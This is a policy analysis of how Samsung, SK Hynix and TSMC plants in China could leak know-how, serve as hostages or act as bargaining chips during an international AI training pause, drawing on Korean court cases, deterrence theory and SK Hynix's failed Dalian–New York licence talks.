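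Reuters obtained the sealed indictment, and BusinessWorld carried the Reuters report. Prosecutors allege that Choi's firm got confidential cleanroom data from an employee of Samoo, an architecture firm that had worked on the Xi'an plant in 2012. They say it got the plant's blueprints from an employee of HanmiGlobal, which had supervised the construction. The new factory was to process 100,000 wafers a month using 20-nanometre DRAM technology, on a site 1.5 kilometres from Samsung's. Foxconn, which prosecutors did not accuse of wrongdoing, pulled out after about a year, and the new factory was never built.

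Choi denies all the charges. When the trial opened in Suwon in July 2023, with six co-defendants, his lawyer told the court that the material contained neither business secrets nor national core technology, according to MalaysiaNow (2023). The lawyer had earlier argued that cleanroom standards are public and that experts could work out the layout from a satellite picture. In a letter from jail, reported by the South China Morning Post, Choi pointed out that the Foxconn plant was for DRAM, whereas Samsung's makes NAND. That difference matters for process recipes but matters less for cleanrooms, since dust ruins both kinds of chip. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of chip engineering, told Reuters that cleanroom and layout data are critical to getting a high proportion of working chips.

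If the charges are true, the plans described a plant in China but leaked through people at Korean contractors. Samsung would have needed contractors wherever it built, so the case is only weak evidence for the leak view.

Choi is also on trial in Seoul over Chengdu Gaozhen, a chip company he set up in 2020 with 400 billion won from a Chinese local government. Prosecutors say stolen Samsung technology cut the company's development time from the usual four or five years to 18 months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Trial of Former Samsung Executive Accused of Leaking Trade Secrets to China*.

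The leaks that seem to have helped a Chinese rival most went to CXMT. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'*, a former Samsung department head named Kim took documents on Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process when he moved there, including data on seven critical steps, and received assets worth tens of billions of won. An appeal court cut his sentence from seven years to six because it found that he had not directly taken part in leaking some of the technology, according to the Miami Herald. The Supreme Court then sent the case back, and he received a slightly longer term.

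In December 2025 prosecutors indicted ten more people. One researcher leaving Samsung for CXMT had copied hundreds of process steps by hand, and CXMT used the notes to reconstruct the sequence, according to *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (Yang, 2025). Prosecutors say that CXMT adapted the process to its own equipment and in 2023 became the first Chinese firm to make 10-nanometre-class DRAM. They also say that the stolen technology gave CXMT a basis for developing HBM.

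One of the ten, a former Samsung engineer named Jeon, described in court how CXMT relied on Samsung's technology, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*. The trial court ruled that the data in his case was a national core technology, Emirates 24/7's *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* reports. An appeal court shortened his sentence in October 2026, according to 이 (2026), *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*.

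Leaked court documents also describe "Project Hefei", which prosecutors say was CXMT's development plan from August 2016. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap* gives the alleged timetable: obtain Samsung's 620-step recipe by September, hire its key engineers by October, and start making wafers in August 2018.

These secrets almost certainly came from Samsung's Korean operations, since its Xi'an plant makes no DRAM.

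| Case | Where the secrets came from | Latest outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix employee and HiSilicon | A subsidiary in China | 18 months, upheld in August 2026; acquitted on hybrid bonding | Baek |
| Choi and the Xi'an blueprints | Staff of contractors that worked on the Xi'an plant (alleged) | Trial still running in September 2025 | BusinessWorld; Asia Business Daily |
| Choi and Chengdu Gaozhen | Samsung in Korea, probably (alleged) | Trial still running in September 2025 | Asia Business Daily |
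| Kim and CXMT | Samsung in Korea | Six years and four months, April 2026 | Asia Business Daily |
| Jeon and CXMT | Samsung in Korea | Seven years, cut to five in October 2026 | 이 |

The owners try to guard their secrets. Prosecutors wrote in the Choi indictment that Samsung limits such plant data to authorised people at the company and its partners. But people with authorised access are best placed to leak, in Korea as much as in Wuxi.

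The plants also employ engineers whom Chinese chipmakers would like to hire. Engineers who work for Samsung or SK Hynix aren't working for CXMT, but the plants train people too, and some of them will leave. The court cases can't show which effect is larger, because an engineer who changes jobs without taking secrets has usually broken no law and so doesn't appear in them.

### Chinese toolmakers and materials suppliers

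Senator Kim, the MATCH Act's other lead sponsor, wants to stop China from gaining the means to produce advanced chips itself. Foreign plants could undermine that aim by buying Chinese tools and helping to improve them. To perfect an etching machine, a toolmaker needs a chipmaker to run wafers through it for months and report the defects. A Chinese toolmaker whose machine was tested this way at Samsung's Xi'an plant would learn from some of the most experienced NAND engineers in the world, and could then sell the improved machine to YMTC.

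Court cases in Korea show that suppliers pick up their customers' secrets. According to Asia Business Daily, employees of one supplier learned a technique for making faster, lower-power DRAM while working with SK Hynix, and passed it to a Chinese chipmaker around 2018. They also used drawings belonging to Semes, Samsung's toolmaking subsidiary, to develop equipment for export to China. The appeal court sentenced one of them, Shin, to 18 months. In the 2025 CXMT case, too, prosecutors said some of SK Hynix's DRAM technology had reached CXMT through a supplier.

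Materials technology is vulnerable in the same way. Asia Business Daily reports that in June 2026 a Korean appeal court upheld a two-and-a-half-year sentence for a researcher who, after missing a promotion, had conspired with a Chinese firm to leak wafer-polishing technology.

All of these leaks came from Korean firms, but none of the cases involves a Chinese supplier that improved by serving Xi'an, Wuxi, Dalian or Nanjing. It is reasonable to suspect that this happens at the four plants, but it is unproven. Their owners have a motive to be careful, since a Chinese machine that works well in Wuxi may be in use at CXMT a year later. But American policy gives plant managers a new reason to try Chinese machines, because they can't be sure of next year's licence for American parts, and a Chinese machine needs no American licence if it contains nothing that Washington controls. Stricter licensing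 might therefore reduce the flow of American tools into China while speeding up the development of Chinese ones.

### Tools moved to other plants

A tool or part could also enter China under a foreign plant's licence and end up in a Chinese company's fab. This is most likely during a conversion, when the plant has old machines to dispose of, or in the routine supply of spare parts, which are small and numerous.

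Ricketts's remark about front companies fits this channel best, and FDD Action, a lobby group that backs the bill, warns of technologies "being diverted". But the evidence they offer, McGuire's figures, shows how much equipment China buys rather than how much is diverted. Chipmaking tools are the largest Dutch export to China, the second-largest Japanese one and the third-largest American one. Most of that is presumably ordinary trade, much of it with Chinese-owned fabs that buy under their own names. Samsung is not a front company, and if it diverted equipment, it would be risking its access to American technology everywhere to help a competitor.

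The resale and inspection conditions of VEU status also made diversion harder. Large machines are hard to hide because the manufacturer's own engineers usually install and service them. The quantity limits in the annual licences should also help, since a plant that orders twice the parts it needs will attract attention. But inspections in China depend on Beijing allowing them, and a coalition imposing a pause on China could not count on that.

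### When a leak would matter in a pause

Leaked know-how would weaken a pause only if it helped Chinese firms make something the coalition was withholding, which in practice means accelerators or HBM. Chinese firms could learn little about making accelerators from TSMC's Nanjing plant, because SMIC already had a 14-nanometre process in 2022. The greater worry is that learning to make good DRAM could help them make HBM, and that risk depends on how much CXMT still has to learn.

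The plants may not leak much. *China's CXMT hits 12nm-class DRAM milestone* (Shilov, 2026) reports that CXMT has reached a 12-nanometre-class process. That is nominally finer than the roughly 14-nanometre process at SK Hynix's Wuxi plant, though the nanometre label doesn't show how many good chips a wafer yields.

CXMT also plans to launch server memory with a more compact cell by the end of 2026, according to *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (Nam, 2026). If F is the width of the smallest feature on the chip, a standard cell takes up 6F² and the new one 4F², so 50% more cells fit in the same area. Samsung and SK Hynix have so far only put this design on their roadmaps. Industry officials caution that CXMT's yields and shipments are still unconfirmed. If it delivers, it will have little left to learn about cell design from the Wuxi plant. Experience of running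 a very large plant at high yield would still be valuable, as would any HBM documents that staff in China can access.

The pause would also have to last long enough for a chipmaker to use the stolen know-how. Project Hefei's alleged timetable allowed two years from getting the recipe to making wafers, and according to prosecutors, CXMT didn't produce 10-nanometre-class DRAM until 2023, seven years after the plan began. Know-how stolen on the first day of a one-year pause would almost certainly come too late to affect it, but could make a difference in a pause of five years or more.

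Chip sales and diverted spare parts would take effect much sooner. But sales of ordinary memory would matter only if the coalition was trying to withhold that too, the amount of AI computing at stake was large, and Chinese suppliers couldn't fill the gap. Diverted parts would have to fit machines that Chinese fabs already own and can't keep running without help.

A coalition could also cause a leak by cutting the plants off. If they ran down, thousands of trained engineers in China would be looking for work at the same time, and CXMT and YMTC would be the obvious employers. The coalition could avoid that by having the owners pay their staff to stay through the pause, or by keeping the plants supplied, though plants that kept running would still have chips to sell in China.

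## The view that the plants are a hostage

If a coalition kept the plants supplied during a pause, its firms would still have factories, inventory and staff within reach of Chinese officials. On the hostage view, that exposure matters more than anything the plants make. Beijing would only have to convince Seoul that Korean firms would lose their business in China if South Korea joined a pause or stayed in one.

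South Korea would be the obvious target for pressure from Beijing. SK Hynix alone has more than half of the HBM market, so a coalition without South Korea could hardly withhold HBM. All the members would share whatever safety a pause brought, but two Korean companies would bear most of the losses at the plants. Beijing would therefore need to outweigh only South Korea's interest in a pause, not the whole coalition's. People have made versions of this argument about export controls and chip alliances rather than an AI pause.

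### Who has made the argument

Korean worries go back at least to 2021, when American opposition stalled SK Hynix's plan to modernise a Chinese factory. In *SK Hynix's Advanced Modernization at Chinese Factory Stalled... Partners 'Watch Closely'*, Lee reported concern that Korean companies would end up "sandwiched" between the United States and China. The worry grew in 2022, when Washington proposed Chip 4, a chip partnership with South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. The Korea Times (2022) asked whether China would retaliate against Samsung and SK if Seoul took part. Taiwan News, drawing on a Korean report, said Seoul was reluctant to put its chipmakers' Chinese plants at risk.

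Chinese state media encouraged that reluctance. According to Asia Economy's *Another Warning on South Korea's 'Chip 4' Participation*, Global Times reminded its readers how much of the two companies' memory came from Wuxi and Xi'an. It didn't threaten the plants, and may not have needed to. In November 2026 the newspaper accused Washington of "leaving South Korea to bear much of the commercial and strategic cost" of its policy. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, quotes that commentary and argues that Beijing is exploiting a real grievance.

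The American analyst Triolo (2023) points to the billions of dollars the Korean firms have sunk into Chinese facilities. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) worries more about Korean dependence on Chinese materials. Taiwan was already having this debate in 1996, when President Lee Teng-hui restricted large and high-technology investments on the mainland, partly because he feared they would give Beijing leverage. His fear applies only weakly to TSMC today, since its Nanjing plant is a small part of the company.

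### What makes a hostage effective

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the study of deterrence, wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat commits someone to do what they would rather not do when the time comes, so the other side will ask whether they would do it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he added that a threat also needs an assurance that compliance will prevent the harm. A government that expects to lose its hostage whatever it does has no reason to comply.

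A simplified version of this reasoning, in notation that isn't Schelling's, separates Seoul's decision from Beijing's. Let *L* be Seoul's loss if Beijing shuts a plant, and *B* the value to Seoul of joining the pause. Seoul thinks the plant has a chance *p* of being lost if it joins, and a chance *q* if it stays out. The threat deters Seoul only if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *B*.

For Beijing, let *H* be the cost of harming the plant, *V* the value of escaping the pause, and *r* the amount by which harming the plant raises the chance of escape. Carrying out the threat pays only if

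*r* × *V* > *H*.

Beijing might still act when the second condition fails, so that its next threat is believed. Schelling also noted that someone can divide a large threat into small steps. Closing Wuxi outright would be expensive, and a threat to do it would be hard to believe. A safety inspection that stops one line for a week would cost little, and officials could repeat it.

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson studied hostages that companies give each other to support a contract. A buyer is less likely to back out if it would forfeit something valuable. But the hostage shouldn't be too attractive to the holder, who might otherwise find an excuse to keep it. Williamson's example is a king who loves two daughters equally and does better to offer the plainer one. By that test, a plant is a fairly safe hostage if it stops working without foreign tools and parts,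 but it invites seizure if Chinese engineers could run it alone. Neither Korean company meant its plants as a pledge; they were ordinary investments whose role changed later because of relations between governments.

### What the owners could lose

Samsung had invested more than $29.8 billion in Xi'an by April 2025, according to a company social-responsibility report cited in the Chinese commentary *为何韩系芯片巨头仍要升级中国工厂 保住竞争力与AI机遇* (2026). SK Hynix paid $8.8 billion for the Intel business that included Dalian. It lent its Wuxi subsidiary 3.3 trillion won in 2020 (Lim, *SK Hynix Grants 3.2 Trillion KRW Loan to Wuxi Subsidiary in China*) and put in another 2.4 trillion won in 2022 (Asia Economy, *SK Hynix Invests 2.394 Trillion KRW in Cash to Chinese Subsidiary*). TSMC announced a $3 billion project when it first went to Nanjing and approved another $2.9 billion in 2021.

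These sums overstate the plants' book value. Chipmakers typically write off their machines over about five years, so the original equipment in Xi'an's first fab, which opened in 2014, should have little book value left. SK Hynix's property, plant and equipment worldwide had a book value of 77.5 trillion won at the end of 2025. The Chinese share must be well below that, because most of the company's fabs and all its EUV machines are in Korea.

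TrendForce's *Memory Giants' China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026) reports that Samsung's Xi'an subsidiary had revenue of about 8.64 trillion won in 2025 and a net profit of 1.11 trillion won. TrendForce describes this as strong momentum, but Asia Business Daily reports that sales fell by about 2.5 trillion won from 2024. Samsung as a whole had revenue of 171.5 trillion won ($119 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), about twenty times Xi'an's revenue for all of 2025. This comparison understates the plant's share of Samsung's business, because memory prices have risen steeply since 2025 and a manufacturing subsidiary's revenue may reflect internal prices rather than what Samsung's customers pay.

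Replacement cost is probably the best guide to what Seoul would fear losing. A modern fab costs $15–25 billion, according to AMRO (2026), a regional economic research body. At that price, replacing the five memory fabs in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian would cost $75–125 billion. The firms could spend less, because some of what these plants make doesn't require the most advanced equipment.

Replacing the capacity would also take years, even with enough money. SK Hynix began building its first fab at Yongin in Korea in February 2025 and expects to open the first cleanroom in early 2027. The remaining five phases should follow by the end of 2030. Once a cleanroom is open, the company has to install tools, some of which take more than a year to arrive when demand is high. A new fab also needs experienced engineers and a reliable supply of power, pure water and gases, and customers have to approve its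 chips. A fair estimate seems to be three years to the first useful output, and five or more to replace a plant the size of Wuxi.

Korea's economy is also exposed to China through chip exports. AMRO notes that China, including Hong Kong, has bought around 60 per cent of them over the past decade. Beijing could put that trade at risk even if Samsung and SK Hynix owned nothing in China.

### What Beijing could do short of seizure

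Chinese officials have used most of the available measures before, though seldom against a chip plant.

| Measure | Precedent | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on purchases | Micron, May 2023 | Washington tightened its chip controls that October; Reuters reported in 2025 that Micron would stop selling server chips to Chinese data centres |
| Export controls on materials | Gallium and germanium, 2023; rare earths, 2025 | No American concession on chips in 2023; a mutual suspension of new controls in November 2025 |
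| Sanctions on a firm | Five US subsidiaries of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, October 2025 | Beijing suspended them for a year when Washington suspended fees on Chinese ships |
| Inspections and boycotts | The Korean retailer Lotte, 2017, after it gave land for an American missile-defence battery | Lotte sold its Chinese supermarkets; the battery stayed, but Seoul said it wasn't considering more |
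| Fines | Taiwan's Far Eastern Group, 2021 | The chairman publicly opposed Taiwanese independence; Taipei's policy didn't change |
| Ban on leaving the country | A Wells Fargo banker, July 2025 | The bank suspended staff travel to China |

Companies made concessions more often than governments did. The partial exceptions are Seoul's reassurance in 2017 and the 2025 truce, when Washington suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries. The truce is the more worrying precedent for a coalition, because Beijing's leverage was a material that American manufacturers couldn't quickly get elsewhere.

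The Micron ban is the closest precedent in the memory business. China's internet regulator announced that the company had failed a security review and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products. Beijing had picked a supplier it could replace. In KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix face collateral damage from Micron chip ban*, an industry official said the operators would turn to YMTC and CXMT, which would hurt the Korean firms too. But a similar ban on Samsung and SK Hynix would be much harder on China. Together with Micron they have more than 90 per cent of the world DRAM market by revenue, and Chinese suppliers couldn't replace the lost Korean supply in a shortage.

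Beijing could also use materials to put pressure on fabs in Korea. ITIF reports that 47.5 per cent of Korea's rare-earth inputs came from China in 2024, while SK Hynix says it gets most of its raw materials, including wafers, from Korea, Japan and the United States. These claims can both be true because a fab uses rare earths in small amounts, often inside parts made by other companies. The Chinese controls of October 2025 would have required case-by-case review of rare earths for making memory with 256 or more layers. Beijing suspended the controls a month later, but they show that it knows how to target advanced chipmakers, and closing the Xi'an plant wouldn't protect Samsung from such a rule.

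The plants give Chinese officials power over people and everyday operations. Most of SK Hynix's employees in China are presumably local, but officials could stop the Korean engineers among them from leaving. Chinese law allows this when a foreigner has an unresolved criminal or civil case. In December 2023 the authorities detained a Korean former Samsung engineer who was working for CXMT, on suspicion of espionage. If a similar detention happened at SK Hynix's Wuxi plant during a pause, families and newspapers in Korea would take up the case within days, regardless of the effect on chip output.

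Recent laws give Beijing further options. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows the government to freeze a sanctioned firm's property in China. It also forbids organisations from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets the victims sue. One foreign company has settled such a claim at a maritime court in Nanjing. If Seoul ordered Samsung to stop selling drives to Chinese AI developers, the Xi'an subsidiary would risk a lawsuit for obeying. A revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since March 2026, adds powers to bar foreign firms from trading with China if they cut off Chinese partners or harm the country's interests.

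SK Hynix is already under one form of pressure, a pricing condition it agreed to as part of its Dalian purchase. The company expects the condition to hold down its Chinese NAND prices in 2026. That may be costly, because SK Hynix cites a Gartner forecast that NAND prices in the second half of the year will be at least three and a half times their level a year earlier. The five-year term ends this month, but the regulator can keep the conditions in force without passing a new rule.

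Chip 4 is the best test of whether Seoul would defy a Chinese warning about chips. Seoul announced in August 2022 that it would attend the preparatory meeting, and South Korea's chip exports to China then fell for 15 months in a row, according to RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies. RSIS links the fall to the decision but judges the short-term losses tolerable. The link is doubtful, because memory prices began to drop worldwide in the third quarter of 2022 and much of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The drop in prices caused SK Hynix to lose 9.1 trillion won in 2023.

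### Wuxi for one quarter

SK Hynix doesn't publish revenue for its Wuxi plant, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of what the company would lose if Beijing stopped production there for three months.

SK Hynix's Wuxi plant brings in an estimated 8 to 11 trillion won a quarter, or roughly $5.5–7.4 billion at the exchange rate in Fortune's report. The company sold about 40.6 trillion won of DRAM in the first quarter of 2026, and Wuxi makes 30 to 40 per cent of its DRAM, none of it HBM. Culpium calculates that HBM was about 8 per cent of the DRAM that SK Hynix shipped in 2025, measured by storage, but 40 per cent of the revenue. That leaves ordinary DRAM with 92 per cent of shipments and 60 per cent of revenue. At the midpoint of 35 per cent of all DRAM, Wuxi makes 38 per cent (35/92) of the ordinary kind and brings in about 23 per cent of DRAM revenue, or 9.3 trillion won a quarter.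 The true figure may be higher, because ordinary DRAM has risen in price since 2025.

SK Hynix could survive that. It made a net profit of 40.3 trillion won in the same quarter, and would have kept about three-quarters of that even if all the lost sales had been profit. The shortage would also push up the price of the DRAM it still made in Korea.

China would lose some of Wuxi's output, and might then lose much more if Seoul told SK Hynix to send its other chips elsewhere. SK Hynix's Chinese sales offices brought in 12.8 trillion won (about $8.9 billion) that quarter, almost all of it from memory, and the company could redirect those chips because it has more orders than it can fill. Some of the buyers may not be in China, and CXMT could replace part of the supply, but the Chinese firms that assemble phones and servers can't ship them without memory. China's loss could therefore be as large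 as SK Hynix's.

If *H* is $8.9 billion a quarter and harming Wuxi has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the pause, Beijing would have to value escaping the pause at about $89 billion a quarter for the threat to be worth carrying out. With an even chance, $18 billion would be enough. A government that regards frontier AI as decisive for its future might well value escape that highly. The example suggests that the threat would be believable if Beijing thought Seoul was wavering, and much less so if Seoul looked determined.

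### Washington as the holder

The same plants can look like Washington's hostages, because American officials decide each year whether the plants get their tools. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the Dalian plant, which SK Hynix had bought to expand its capacity, had entangled the company in American restrictions. When VEU status ended, The Diplomat (2025) suggested that Washington could use the new licences to extract more investment in the United States.

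At Dalian, however, the United States' hold over the plants has also harmed the United States, which lost an investment it wanted. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York, partly with revenue from a larger Dalian plant. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that Washington didn't approve the tools for Dalian and that Solidigm has now scrapped the New York plants. The United States has other means of pressure, though. President Trump has just threatened tariffs of up to 300 per cent on companies that don't build in America, and US trade officials have proposed duties of up to 25 per cent on Korean products.

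The owners are looking for ways to reduce Washington's leverage over them. Both Korean firms have been testing etching machines from the Chinese toolmaker AMEC for about two years, for possible use in their Chinese plants, according to China Economic Review's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chips as hedge against US controls* (2026), which cites Reuters. A month earlier, Chen's *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (2026) reported that they were replacing some Chinese tools with Korean and American ones. The two reports would be consistent if the firms wanted Chinese tools only in their Chinese plants, but neither establishes that.

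Washington's hold over the plants also affects Beijing's. If the coalition meant to stop supplying the plants during a pause, Seoul would expect to lose much of their value even if it stayed out. In the notation above, *q* would rise towards *p*, and Beijing would have little left to threaten. If the coalition exempted the plants, as the MATCH Act's drafters have done, the plants would keep their value and Beijing could still threaten it, leaving the owners more exposed to Chinese controls.

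### A hostage that loses value

Critics of the hostage view can reply that the owners' exposure in China will shrink over time. In *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers' exports*, Oxford Analytica expects Samsung and SK Hynix to shift production away from China gradually, at some cost and to Beijing's annoyance. They have the money to do it. PBS reports a $518 billion plan for new chip plants in Korea, with two fabs from each company in the country's southwest. Culpium puts SK Hynix's announced spending in Korea at 1.1 quadrillion won over eight years.

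The companies are still investing in China, however. SK Hynix spent 581 billion won on Wuxi in 2025, about twice the previous year's amount, and 441 billion won on Dalian. Samsung raised its spending on Xi'an by two-thirds to 465 billion won. But Wuxi and Dalian together received less than 4 per cent of SK Hynix's spending on property, plant and equipment that year, and the company has also been moving ageing machines from China back to Korea, according to TrendForce.

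Chinese competition is also reducing the plants' value. ITIF expects YMTC and CXMT to push Korean suppliers out of the Chinese market, much as local firms did to foreign makers of solar panels and telecoms equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix would then have less to lose, so a threat to the plants would worry them less. But the threat would be easier to believe, since Chinese buyers would no longer need the plants and Beijing would have less reason not to harm them.

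Li, in *Why is China so concerned at the prospect of South Korea joining*, found that Beijing was worried in 2022 about losing critical Korean supplies, and the memory shortage has given it more reason to worry. Neither side can easily replace the Wuxi plant in the next few years. SK Hynix won't finish its first Yongin fab until the end of 2030, so if a pause began in 2027, Wuxi would still have most of its value as a hostage.

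## The view that the plants are a bargaining chip

Beijing can put pressure on the plants because their owners want to keep them. If China wants to keep them too, the coalition could offer to continue supplying them, or to let them expand, as long as Chinese developers hold their training below an agreed limit.

An embargo on accelerators and HBM that stays in place whatever China does gives Beijing no reason to comply. Relaxing that embargo as a reward would give China the chips that the pause depends on withholding. Parts for a memory plant would maintain China's supply of storage and working memory, and local suppliers' orders, without adding any accelerators. The profits would go to Korean firms. Washington already decides on the licences every year, so it could probably attach a condition without a new law. It could also grant permission in small amounts, such as a few months of spare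 parts or the tools for one production line.

For the trade to work, China has to want the plants running, and the coalition has to be able to grant and withhold the permission. Beijing also has to believe that the coalition will restore the permission if China complies.

### What the plants are worth to Beijing

The best evidence that China wants the output is its market regulator's decision on the Intel purchase, which SMM's *The General Administration of Market Supervision attached restrictive conditions* (2021) reproduces in translation. The decision requires SK Hynix to keep expanding its output of enterprise drives and to keep supplying all its products to Chinese customers on fair terms. The regulator was worried about prices. SK Hynix and the Intel business together had 50 to 55 per cent of the Chinese market for the main type of enterprise drive in 2020.

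Asia Business Daily's *China Grants Conditional Approval for SK Hynix's Acquisition of Intel NAND Business* says the obligation is to expand production at the Dalian plant itself. The published conditions mention only the drives, so SK Hynix could perhaps meet them with chips from Korea. Either way, a Chinese regulator wants more drives from the company, while American officials withhold the tools that would let Dalian make more of the chips inside them.

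That decision is five years old, and Beijing may need the plants less now. By March 2026, China's leading NAND maker had started mass production at 294 layers, slightly more than Samsung's newest lines in Xi'an, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Advances Xi'an to 236-Layer NAND* (2026). The NAND shortage has also begun to ease. Prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027 after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A promise of more NAND from Dalian would therefore tempt Beijing less in 2027 than it would have in the summer of 2026, and Wuxi's DRAM is probably the better offer.

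How much restraint could such an offer buy? Let *W* be what the plants' continued operation is worth to China, and *R* the value of the AI training it would give up by complying. Suppose the coalition keeps supplying the plants with probability *g* if China complies, and with probability *n* if it doesn't. The offer alone is enough only if

(*g* − *n*) × *W* > *R*.

*R* is smaller than the value of escaping the pause, because the embargo on chips would already limit what Chinese developers could train. But *W* isn't very large. Wuxi's revenue is roughly $6 billion a quarter, and that probably overstates the plant's value to China, since the money goes to a Korean company and many of the chips leave the country. If *g* is 0.9 and *n* is 0.4, the offer is worth $3 billion a quarter to Beijing. Using all of SK Hynix's Chinese sales ($8.9 billion a quarter) for *W* raises that only to about $4.5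 billion. A government that sees frontier AI as decisive wouldn't stop training for that much. It might stop if the embargo had already made its training slow and expensive, and so had left it little to give up.

### Solidigm's offer to Washington

The coalition's ability to grant or withhold permissions is easier to judge, because SK Hynix spent much of 2026 trying to get one of this kind.

SK Hynix finished Mod B, the second building at Dalian, in 2023, during a slump in memory prices, and never bought all the tools for it. The company's annual licence for 2026 allowed only limited quantities of equipment. By March 2026 prices had recovered, and TrendForce relayed a Korean report that Mod B was effectively the company's only available site for more NAND. SK Hynix had converted one Korean fab from NAND to DRAM and planned to use its newest ones for DRAM too. In July, TrendForce's *SK hynix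 Reportedly Revives Dalian Plant 2 Expansion in 2H26* (2026) reported that the company planned to start installing equipment in Mod B in the second half of the year.

SK Hynix's plant in Dalian needs American tools. It uses machines from Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, according to TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* (2026). The same article says that Solidigm, the SK Hynix subsidiary that runs the plant, was selling every drive it could make.

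In late August Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler. AsiaOne reported that, according to a person familiar with the talks, the officials seemed excited about a possible NAND plant in the United States and eager to reach an agreement. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between then and early November, and rewrote their licence applications several times in consultation with the department.

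The terms became public in mid-October. Solidigm would build the American plant if Washington let it bring more tools into Mod B, and sales from a busier Dalian plant would help pay for the construction. SK Hynix disputed part of this, saying it was installing equipment in Mod B in close consultation with the US government and with its approval, and was not trying to expand capacity, 권 reports.

That denial is hard to reconcile with what people close to the talks said about the company needing to make more NAND, and more advanced NAND, in China. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as added capacity. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) explains that SK Hynix argues that putting tools in an empty cleanroom adds no capacity, because it built the room in 2023. By that definition the denial is true, but Dalian would still make more chips. The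 company may also have been referring only to tools that its 2026 licence already covered.

*SK Hynix's Solidigm ties US$45B US NAND fab to Washington nod* (Chen, 2026) reports that the investment under discussion had reached $45 billion by 28 October. The money was becoming harder to raise, though, because five days earlier SK Hynix had suspended its plan to list Solidigm on the stock market. Nam reports that on 29 October SK Hynix told regulators it was reviewing ways to expand Solidigm's production but had decided nothing.

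At a meeting around the same time, Kessler held to the department's 2025 policy against upgrades and expansion, though he did not formally refuse the application. The two sides were also negotiating a separate 2027 licence for equipment to keep the existing plant running, so Kessler could block expansion at Dalian without stopping maintenance there.

To buy the tools, SK Hynix would have needed both approval from the Commerce Department and a waiver of the Treasury's restrictions on outbound investment. Treasury officials said they would wait to see what Commerce did. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on economic and security relations with China, said that none of it would go ahead without the White House's approval.

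Solidigm formally told New York officials on 3 December that it was withdrawing. It also gave up its option to lease the site in Marcy, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). A day later, the Commerce Department had still not granted the extra licences. The governor's spokesperson blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. Anthony Picente, the county executive, said Solidigm still needed licences and a federal tax credit was due to expire at the end of the year.

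One of Reuters' sources said the slowdown in the NAND market contributed to the decision, so it is unclear whether a licence in November would have saved the project. SK Hynix says Solidigm is still looking at ways to expand but has no confirmed plan (Kim, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 美 60조원 낸드 공장 계획 철회*).

### Who was bargaining with whom

In this case a company was bargaining with Washington. It offered to build in New York, and the reported terms required nothing from China. The talks therefore show that permission to expand matters to the owner, but they reveal little about what Beijing would give for it. Solidigm would have owned the New York plants and sold their output, so its concession was the extra cost of building there rather than somewhere cheaper, not the full $45 billion.

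The case does show that Washington can withhold tools, since officials held them up for months while an investment they wanted was at stake. They had less success in granting anything. Lutnick and Kessler liked the idea in August, but by December the company had neither a licence nor a formal refusal. If American diplomats promised Beijing tools for Dalian in return for a halt in training, the same departments would have to approve them. A president who had made a pause depend on the deal could presumably order them to. But Kessler would still object to adding chip production in China, and he would have to set that objection aside for a country that the coalition was already trying to restrain.

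Each commercial deal over the plants also leaves the coalition less to offer China, because Washington can't trade the same permission to both a company and Beijing. Kim reports that SK Hynix discussed the New York factory while the Trump administration was threatening tariffs on companies that did not expand in the United States. If Washington had approved the tools for Mod B in exchange for that factory, it could not later have made them conditional on Beijing's conduct without breaking its word to SK Hynix, which might then have stopped building in New York.

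Governments have also negotiated over chips since Washington announced in August 2025 that it would end VEU status. The White House's fact sheet on the November 2025 truce with Beijing mentions none of the four plants, but it does mention the Chinese facilities of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Beijing had stopped exports from those facilities after the Dutch government intervened in the company, and it agreed under the truce to let exports resume. A chip plant in China has therefore already been part of a deal with Washington, although Beijing was the side withholding supplies.

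The joint fact sheet that Washington and Seoul published the same month covers tariffs on Korean chips but not the plants' licences. Neither document shows what officials discussed in private, or what they raised when they met in 2026.

Beijing directed its public response to the Dalian dispute at the companies. According to Lee, Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. One would expect this from a government that hopes to pull the owners away from Washington, and nothing in it suggests that Beijing would offer Washington concessions in return for the licences.

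### Whether Beijing would trust the promise

Less than two years after widening VEU status, Washington announced that it would withdraw it, and the reason it gave had nothing to do with China's conduct. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the next administration might end a pause deal for an equally unrelated reason.

Annual licences may be a better basis for trust. A government that fears betrayal will prefer a series of small exchanges to one large one, because it risks only a little each time. If Washington renewed the licences promptly several times while China complied, each side would have some reason to trust the other. The 2025 truce was similar, with each side suspending some of its new controls for a year.

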